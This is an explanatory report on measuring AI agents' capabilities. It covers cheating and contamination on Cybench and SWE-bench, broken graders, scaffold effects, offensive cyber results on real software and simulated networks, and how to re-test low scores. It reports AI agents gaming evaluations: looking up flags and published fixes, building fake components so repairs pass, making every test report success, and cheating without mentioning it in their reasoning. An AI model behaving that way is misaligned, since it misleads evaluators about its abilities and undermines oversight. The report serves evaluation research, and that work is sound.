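The 26.1% understates what the models could do, because an agent that looks up an answer might also have found it unaided. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 11 of them with cheating. With the mild instruction, it passed 20, all of them clean. GPT-5.4 went from 10 passes, only two clean, to 11 passes, nine of them clean. A pass also counted as cheated if the agent only searched for the challenge by name, so some searches may have turned up nothing useful. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the two rates to cheating, but judging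 by the clean rates under the two instructions, the inflation was probably closer to five to seven points.

That estimate is also rough because they ran each combination of model, task and instruction only once, and they calculate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance. The stricter instruction may also have made some agents too cautious. Opus 4.8, for example, passed only 14 tasks under it.

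Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found it in at least 0.3% of the logs they reviewed for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit that found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%).

These figures measure different things. CAISI measured the share of all attempts, including failures, that succeeded by cheating. Its agents had no search tool and had to reach the web through the command line, and only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found solutions that way. CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model it tested tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none ever guessed correctly.

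AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and uses "cheat" without implying an intent to deceive. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and believes that no undetected cheating has raised its published results.

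A cheating rate therefore depends on the model, the opportunities evaluators give it to cheat, and what they count as cheating. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants such opportunities, warns that a low rate shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted".

Coding agents can find answers the same way, because the real projects in these benchmarks have already published their fixes. When Liu and Han first ran their experiments with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix. They discarded those runs and started again offline. Dan and colleagues found that, with GitHub blocked, one leading model could still solve 237 of the 351 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose solutions it had copied, a majority, as with Opus 4.8 on Cybench. The other 114 amount to almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, though a few of those failures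 may be due to chance.

### Faulty tests

A fault in the grader or the instructions can raise or lower a score. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a main reason. OpenAI had also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

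That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote only sound repairs, without knowing what the hidden tests required, should fail many of them. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 solves 93% to 95% of the tasks in Liu and Han's experiment. A correct repair can happen to meet the tests' requirements, but a model can also pass by remembering the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes. So the same bad test can fail a model that works out a good repair and pass one that remembers the original.

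OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required class names that the instructions didn't give. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

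The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have an interest in retiring contaminated benchmarks, since they can make rival models look better. But the later repair of SWE-bench Pro supports OpenAI's criticism. Dan and colleagues, whose team includes one of the benchmark's original developers, changed or removed 480 tasks and classified them by their main defect. Most of the defects would have lowered scores.

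| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grader or the environment | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Tests check too little of the change | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Raises |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The first row overstates the harm, because 223 of its tasks needed changes only to their grading files, and many of these may never have rejected a correct repair. The second row is stronger evidence. One of its tasks was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample" without the ".app" at the end, but the instructions omitted this detail, and no system had solved the task. After the engineers added the detail, all five systems they tried solved it.

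Such faults can also penalise good work. On one task, every correct fix also updates a sample settings file, but the old grader could not apply its tests if the agent had changed that file. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together lost 44 runs to faults of this kind, and none after the grader was repaired.

Weak tests have the opposite effect. In one removed task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new storage feature, so a version that never stored anything would have passed. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified with an agent that made every test report success.

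### Tuning on the test

Developers usually try several versions of a scaffold and publish the best. If they choose it on the same tasks they report, they also choose the version that had the most luck. Suppose a team builds m scaffolds that are all equally good, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the m scores will exceed the true one by an average of

σ × e(m),

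where e(m) is the expected maximum of m standard normal variables, about 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Liu and Han's reruns give realistic values of σ. Two identical runs on their 45 hardest tasks typically differ by 5.4 points, so a single run has a standard deviation of 5.4/√2, or 3.8. For SWE-bench Verified, they cite ten reruns of an unchanged setup with standard deviations above 1.5 points.

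| Equally good scaffolds tried | Average overstatement, 45 tasks | Average overstatement, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

A team that tried ten versions on the smaller set could thus report a gain of almost six points without any improvement. This calculation covers only random variation between runs. Developers also fit the scaffold to particular tasks when they read the failed attempts and fix what went wrong, as Palisade's researchers did on InterCode-CTF. Some of those fixes will help on new tasks and some won't, and only testing on new tasks can show which. Wei and colleagues, working on the same benchmark, kept 36 tasks out of development for this reason.

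Worked examples in the prompt can also inflate a score if they come from the test set. If three of the 36 reported tasks appear as examples, the score could rise by as much as eight percentage points, because the model can copy their solutions. Examples can also help legitimately by showing the model how to use its tools, as one did for GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent experiments. An evaluator who sees only the score cannot distinguish the two kinds of gain, so the examples have to come from tasks outside the test.

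### When the scaffold makes the decisions

In some benchmarks the scaffold does so much of the task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ComtradeBench, a test of extracting data from an unreliable service. The agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

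The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, paged through the records and submitted the result, which were the skills the benchmark was supposed to test. The grader was also flawed. It checked the submission's format and the agent's own account of its work but not the data, so an invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct one.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed the scaffold so that the model made the decisions again, and graded the records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a test with seven of the models, neither change was enough alone. Every model submitted identical data under the original scaffold, so a better grader couldn't separate them, and the original grader missed most of the real differences.

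The zeros don't show a complete lack of skill, because the new arrangement also requires the model to write out the whole list of records, and a weak model may fail at that even if it handles the faulty service correctly. ComtradeBench is also an extreme case, since its scaffold left the model little to do except fill in a few slots. But scaffolds also affect scores when the grader is sound. On τ-bench, which grades customer-service agents on outcomes, switching among four official scaffolds moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models.

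### The model or the system?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the benchmark fits only the 99.9% score.

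One view is that only the model's own contribution should count. A benchmark of general reasoning doesn't serve its purpose if engineers can supply part of the reasoning in advance, and a comparison between companies is unfair if one uses a scaffold made for its own model. The Next Web took this side in the title of its article on the scores, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

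The other view is that the score should describe the whole system, because nobody uses a model without a scaffold. A customer who can buy the model with its context-management features will get the better performance, and so will an attacker. Dan and colleagues take this approach for practical reasons, and report each result for a "system", which they define as a combination of a model, a scaffold and a reasoning-effort setting.

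Zhang, Motaali and colleagues offer a rule that settles many such cases. The evaluator lists the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure and checks that the scaffold leaves all of them to the model. If it does not, the evaluator can either return those decisions to the model or call the result a system score. ComtradeBench failed this check. Incalmo attacked simulated networks through prepared programs, so its result should also be called a system score if the claim is about carrying out an attack, although the model chose the targets and the order of the work.

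Astra's 99.9% is harder to classify. Context management controls how much of its own history the model sees, but doesn't tell it how a puzzle works. If the added features only manage context, the model still worked out the puzzles, and the lower score partly reflects a scaffold that handled its memory badly. The 99.9% is then good evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support, but poor evidence that it is ahead of a model tested only in the standard scaffold, since that model might gain as much from features designed for it. If OpenAI's engineers had built in strategies for this kind of puzzle, part of the score would reflect their work rather than the model's ability.

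### Telling real gains from false ones

Reading the transcripts is the most direct check, because a score doesn't show how the agent reached it. Automated reviewers make this practical, but in the Dreadnode audit the reviewing model missed some of the cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the team added the pattern search. CAISI found its reviewers more reliable when they also had the intended solution. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

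Evaluators can also close the suspected route and run the test again, as Dan and colleagues did by blocking GitHub. They found a second route in the same way. Some agents that could not download a missing component built a fake one, and their repairs passed in the agents' own working environment. The same repairs failed when the grader applied them to a fresh copy of the project.

Some checks on a benchmark don't require a model. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, the original developers' fixes pass every task and empty submissions fail every task. A simple script or an invented answer would have exposed ComtradeBench's flaws just as easily. Passing such checks does not prove that a benchmark is sound. For instance, Palisade's test for remembered flags could not detect a remembered method.

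Fresh tasks are the best check on tuning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) applies this idea to tables of data, with a shortcut planted in the public portion but not in the held-out portion. A better solution raises an agent's score on both portions, while the shortcut raises it mainly on the public one, so the gap between the two gains indicates how much of the public gain came from the shortcut.

Each of these restrictions can be too strict. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the centre now runs coding tests offline but lets hacking agents install software and visit approved sites. Its transcripts had shown hacking agents using the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. One of its older prompts forbade agents to look up any additional information about a flaw. That rule also barred them from downloading the program's source code, which human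 researchers routinely study, so an agent that obeyed it could have scored lower than it would have performed in practice.

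## Did the higher scores carry over to real software?

When Glazunov and Brand published Naptime's results in June 2024, they cautioned that such tools needed "substantial progress" before they could have a meaningful effect on a security researcher's daily work. Each of Meta's test programs contained a bug that the model could always reach through command-line input. In a large project, however, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding how much of the system an attacker can control. They thought solving the isolated challenges was closer to fuzzing one part of a program during a manual review than to independent research.

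Naptime therefore discredited Meta's measurement but did not settle whether Meta was right to forecast that models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence. That depended on what 2024's models could do with real software.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

The first evidence came two months later, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA (2024) reported that the entrants found 22 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 15 of them. They also found a flaw that nobody had planted, in the widely used database engine SQLite. It was a null-pointer dereference, which usually does no more than crash the program.

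This result prompted Google to look for a more serious flaw in SQLite using Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind that grew out of Naptime. In early October 2024, the team reported a probably exploitable flaw that made SQLite write outside a memory buffer. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

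The agent had a good deal of help from Google's researchers, who collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and showed it a change with its description. They asked it to check the current code for related problems that the developers might have missed. They thought this suited current models better than an open-ended search, because it gave the models a definite theory to start from. The flaw the agent found was only loosely related to the change it started with, as often happens when people do this work.

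Feedback helped the agent here, as it had in the Naptime log. Its first test failed because it relied on a component missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent read the error message, searched the code for a substitute and continued. Google's team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They described one successful run and did not say how many runs had found nothing, so there is no success rate to compare with Naptime's.

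That run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Glazunov and Brand had also used in their tests, although Google may have updated it in between. So one real find did not require a new generation of models.

On this evidence, Meta's forecast for the models of early 2024 was probably right. Two publicly reported flaws in one program did not disrupt attack or defence, and Google's team called its results highly experimental. Attackers don't publish their successes, so the public record may be incomplete. But a score of 0.05 gave no reason to expect that an agent would find an exploitable flaw in SQLite within six months.

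Big Sleep's later finds included a flaw in versions of SQLite already in use. Google said it had identified the flaw before anyone could exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares the results with those of the semifinal.

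| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The totals include any flaw found by at least one team's system, much as in pass@k. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the final based on the teams' code and the competition's records, counts 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, while DARPA counted 18, 11 of them patched.

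The flaws were planted in real code. Most were modelled on old bugs but were new, which reduced the risk of contamination. Thirty of the 63 were in tasks where the system received a recent code change and had to look for flaws there, an approach similar to the one Google's team had used with Big Sleep.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the competitors could have done without language models. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The comparison favours fuzzing, because the researchers aimed it at parts of each project they knew contained a flaw. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit the language models for most of these. The models were especially useful where inputs needed a complicated format or a recent change pointed to the problem.

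Reliability affected the ranking more than skill did. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The second- and third-placed systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because the compiled test files for Wireshark, a network analysis program, took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three, but a benchmark of 100-line programs can't measure that kind of reliability.

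Automatic grading was also less trustworthy on real code. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code and a simple repair agent patch the planted flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the simple agent's 57. Some rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. About a fifth of the patches from the two most successful teams were wrong.

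The rise from 37% to 86% doesn't show how much newer models helped, because the teams also had an extra year of engineering, larger budgets and different rules. Theori, which came third, relied mainly on models from 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models because its developers believed that cheaper ones would be enough if the surrounding software divided the work well.

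### Novices with chatbots and with agents

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research institute, to test whether AI helps unskilled attackers, which is a different question from whether it can find flaws for defenders. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack sequences on practice systems, half of them with access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to AI raised completion rates on the easiest sequence by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI.

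The participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves and report back. Refusals also slowed them down. Half of those with AI access encountered at least one, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the people in the trial had up to eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

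This is strong evidence that the barrier to solving these challenges had fallen, but it does not show why, because the retest used newer models, put them in an agent scaffold and removed the novice at the same time. RAND does not report running the trial's models in Claude Code, which would show how much the scaffold contributed, or giving novices the newer models as chatbots, which would show how much the newer models contributed. Claude Code had solved 19 of 20 challenges in Palisade's competition six months before the trial began, which is some indirect evidence that the scaffold helped. But those were different challenges, and experienced researchers had written the prompt.

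Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that an earlier model had left on a target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Their claim that novices can now do this is also an inference, because they ran the agent themselves, but it is reasonable for anyone able to install Claude Code.

### From a crash to a working exploit

Many of Naptime's successes were only crashes. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets beyond a crash on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It uses 41 known flaws, with V8's normal defences switched on. The agent receives the code change that fixed the flaw and has up to 300 steps. It can earn credit for each of 16 achievements, rather than a single pass or fail, and software can verify each one without a model as judge.

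Lee and Brumley ran every model in the same plain scaffold, and also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each pairing of model and scaffold took to each stage, counting the best of three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview, plain | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, Codex | Claude Opus 4.7, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| Gain some control inside V8's protected memory | 35 | 13 | 20 | 12 |
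| Get past that protection | 21 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is one of the few experiments that vary the model and the scaffold separately on real software. Codex, the vendor's scaffold, helped GPT-5.5 reach the final stage on one more flaw. It made more difference at the second stage and cut the cost of an attempt from about $51 to $10. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached the final stage on 18 flaws with no special scaffold, at about $204 per attempt.

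Mid-attempt reminders from the scaffold to submit partial work or keep going raised GPT-5.5's count at the second stage from 13 to 22 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's attempts ended in technical errors.

Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read Mythos Preview's transcripts and compared its work to that of a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. But the agents did not have to find the flaws, and models may have read about some of them in training. Lee and Brumley also leave out making an exploit work reliably on versions other than the one tested and turning it into something usable against a victim, both of which matter to an attacker.

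### Simulated company networks

AISI builds practice networks, which it calls ranges, to test whether agents can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

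Better models probably account for most of this progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two ranges. McFadyen and colleagues describe the scaffold for The Last Ones as a standard ReAct-style agent with ordinary security tools, so a specially built scaffold does not explain the progress.

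AISI warned that both ranges were easier than many real networks. The ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It was meant to be much harder, with stronger protections and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

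AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve this range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong mainly because better models arrived sooner than AISI expected.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways in which Zero Energy still falls short of a real attack. Automatic protection software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' main defences because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that apply to the models' public versions. However, AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results.

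Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Real targets with no planted flaws

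Irregular's FrontierCyber tests agents on real products, including phones, databases and hosted services, with their own defences in place. The agent gets a goal and a starting point but no hint about where to look, and the products contain no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes how Irregular detects partial success. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If an agent that should be confined to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past the browser's limits.

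In early runs, models solved some of the challenges and found new flaws in several live systems. On one phone, a model combined several flaws to reach private information. Irregular had not yet published detailed results, so there were no success rates to compare with other benchmarks. Scores will also be hard to compare over time, because a vendor may fix a flaw or someone may publish it between tests. Irregular therefore ties each score to a fixed set of product versions.

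None of these results shows how an agent performs against people trying to stop it. RAND and AISI both want tests with active defenders, though RAND notes that these tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-based security testing, told Axios that testers are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

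### How long the gap lasted

The time between Naptime's scores and similar achievements on real software depends on the skill.

| Skill | Naptime's result on small programs | First similar result on real software | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single memory flaw | June 2024 | SQLite, October 2024 | 4 months |
| Finding most of the flaws in a test set | June 2024 | AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 14 months |
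| Taking control of a program | June 2024 | V8, May 2026 | 23 months |

The SQLite find owed little to better models, since both results used Gemini 1.5 Pro. It needed a well-chosen starting point and a scaffold that could handle a large project. By the AI Cyber Challenge final, the teams had newer models, but also fuzzers, bigger budgets and a year to prepare, and no published experiment separates the effects of these factors. For V8, the difference came almost entirely from the model, because eight publicly available models failed in the same scaffold in which Mythos Preview produced 18 working exploits.

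These gaps are rough because the dates come from public reports or competitions, and a system may have had the same ability earlier. The tasks also differ in difficulty. V8 is far better protected than Meta's 100-line programs, so part of the 23 months reflects a harder problem rather than a delay in transferring the same skill. There is no date for attacks on company networks because AISI's ranges are simulations without a security team that responds.

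## What does a low score show, and how should one be tested and reported?

Meta's score of 0.05 accurately measured how GPT-4 Turbo did when it had to answer immediately and without tools. It was weak evidence of what the model could do for an attacker, who would not face those limits.

### Why "can" and "cannot" need different evidence

One valid success in any scaffold the claim allows is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require knowing that every allowed scaffold fails, including those nobody has built yet.

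Let p(s) be the average score a model would reach in scaffold s over many runs, with the tasks and the grader fixed. If A is a set of allowed scaffolds and B contains everything in A and possibly more, then

max p(s) over A ≤ max p(s) over B.

Allowing more scaffolds can raise the best score but never lower it. GPT-4 Turbo's results on SWE-bench Lite show how this affects a claim about a 10% score.

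| Allowed scaffolds | Best score | "Can solve 10%" | "Cannot solve 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch from retrieved files | 2.67% | No evidence | Looks true |
| The same, plus a shell with a worked example | 11.00% | True | False |
| The same, plus SWE-agent | 18.00% | True | False |

An addition to the scaffold that lowers a model's score doesn't change what the model has been shown to do. The live terminal cut GPT-4o's Cybench score from 17.5% to 10.0%, but the model's best known score was still 17.5%. Published scores include some luck, however, so the highest of several tends to overstate the best true score, and a record near the claimed level needs a fresh run to confirm it.

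The argument holds only if the success is valid and the grader stays the same. The first condition rules out passes like those on Meta's memory tests where the program stopped before reaching the planted bug. Williams and colleagues showed why the second matters by scoring the same patches twice on 19 of their tasks. 45.9% passed the full set of tests, but 69.4% passed when the scoring left out the end-to-end tests, which start the server and send it requests as a user would.

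Finally, the wider set must not include scaffolds that supply the answer, or every model would count as able to do every task. Web search can break this condition when contestants have published their solutions. A second model can also break it, which is less obvious. Palisade's best result on InterCode-CTF relied on plans by o1-preview, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o could do alone.

Evaluators can still say that a model "cannot" do something if they specify which agents the claim covers. For example, they can test, though imperfectly, the claim that "no agent that a small team could build in a month from public tools will solve more than 10% of these tasks." If they try to build an agent that does better and fail, that is evidence for the claim, but its strength depends on how the agent failed. An agent that stalls with tokens left, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on AISI's simulated company attack,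 has probably reached a limit of the model, whereas an attempt that the scaffold cuts off in the middle of useful work is very weak evidence of such a limit.

### Ranking, description or upper bound

People use low scores to argue that one model is weaker than another, that a current product does a job badly, or that a model's ability stops at some level. These claims need different tests. A fixed scaffold is defensible for ranking models, even if every score falls short of the model's best, as long as other scaffolds would rank them the same way. A product should be tested with the scaffold its customers get. Testing the limit of a model's ability requires the strongest scaffold, settings and budget available, and the result holds only until someone finds better ones.

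In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues complain that readers switch between different meanings of a score without noticing. Readers treat the same score as a property of the model when papers compare models, as a sign of the field's progress on a benchmark, and as a property of the agent when deciding whether to deploy it. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last meaning well defined, because a model and a scaffold always produce the score together.

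Defenders of standard minimal scaffolds mostly want to rank models. Williams and colleagues chose mini-SWE-agent so that every model would use the same scaffold. They acknowledged that this might understate what a model can do in its developer's own scaffold, but they found no gain when they compared it with Codex and Claude Code. A minimal scaffold can also come with a generous budget. Only 42 of their 1,749 attempts (2.4%) failed by reaching the limit of 350 steps or 210 minutes.

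Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models, either fixing the scaffold or deliberately varying it. But they object that any standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. They cite a case on SWE-bench Pro in which adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, although the tool added only about two points, a change small enough for chance to matter. They also argue that averaging over more benchmarks won't solve the problem, since each benchmark brings its own scaffold and there is no reason for the effects to cancel out. A fixed scaffold also hides improvements that users could get from a better one. In one experiment they cite, an automated search for better scaffolds raised GPT-5.4's single-attempt score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

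People who study dangerous capabilities want strong elicitation for a different reason, because an attacker could also improve a model's performance. Turtayev and colleagues raised the InterCode-CTF score a long way with well-known methods and little engineering, so they ended their paper by calling for stronger evaluations of risky capabilities.

The evidence from Williams and colleagues supports using a minimal scaffold to compare the strongest coding models. It is weaker for models at the bottom of their ranking, where Inkling S scored 35%, because the team tested the weaker models with only one scaffold. Even a carefully measured score from a minimal scaffold is only a starting point for estimating an upper bound.

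### What zero successes prove

A score of zero looks like the firmest kind of low score, and its meaning is easy to work out. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
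|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

So 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. (Statistical software may give 16.8%, because it allows for error in both directions.) An agent with a 14% success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 20 attempts. Lower rates can matter too. Irregular's model that succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, at $224 per success, would fail 20 times in a row about 71% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped after 20 attempts would probably see no successes.

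If the 20 attempts are at 20 different tasks, the bound applies to the average success rate across them. One task could have a rate far above 14% while the others are near zero.

The bound also applies only to the configuration that produced the failures. In Glazunov and Brand's plain-prompt runs, GPT-4 Turbo made twenty attempts at each buffer-overflow task and never earned full credit, which puts its rate of full solutions on any one task below 14% with that prompt. In Naptime, the same model averaged 0.71 with a single attempt at each task. Another thousand plain-prompt attempts would have tightened the bound without revealing anything about performance in Naptime, because failures with a common cause, such as having no way to run the program, continue until someone removes the cause.

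### How to re-test a low score

The cases suggest a procedure whose steps are ordered so that a gain from a repaired test or a lucky run isn't mistaken for an effect of the scaffold.

1. Reproduce the score with the original prompt, scaffold and limits. Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 where Meta had published 0.05, which gave them their own baseline and a first idea of how far the number could drift.

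2. Read the failed attempts before changing anything. The logs that Turtayev and colleagues read showed agents running out of steps with the flag in hand, and about 10% of the command outputs were too long for the model's context window.

3. Repair the tasks and the grader, then score the original configuration again. The minimum check is that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. Turtayev and colleagues corrected a flag stored in the wrong format. Williams and colleagues began with 156 candidate tasks, had to change the tests for 27 and kept 53. The rescoring is necessary because a new grader can move a score by itself, as Naptime's crash detector did when it doubled GPT-4 Turbo's plain result.

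4. Let the model reason before it answers, and change nothing else. Naptime's published results lack this comparison. With current models, the evaluator should also raise the reasoning-effort setting until it stops helping. Claude Opus 5 went from 74% to 75% on SWE-Serve when Williams and colleagues moved it from high to maximum effort, while the cost per task rose by 76%.

5. Add feedback and tools, one at a time if the budget allows. GPT-4's large gain on InterCode's database questions came from seeing the results of its queries. A tool can also do damage, as SWE-agent's one-at-a-time search results did, so each one needs its own test with each model.

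6. Raise the steps, the token budget and the number of attempts until the score levels off. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain from longer attempts in Naptime shows why. The share of failed attempts that ended at a limit is a useful early sign, since a large share means that the limits are still holding the agent back.

7. Remove the parts one by one, including the likeliest causes of the gain, which Palisade's ablation never removed. Rerun the whole configuration to see how far the score moves by chance, as Liu and Han did, and take the final score from tasks that played no part in development, as Wei and colleagues did.

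8. Audit the successes. When Williams and colleagues ran a trial with open internet access, all three models they tried fetched published solutions to the tasks. For the real evaluation they blocked those sites and checked the record of every attempt. Some agents still tried, but none got through.

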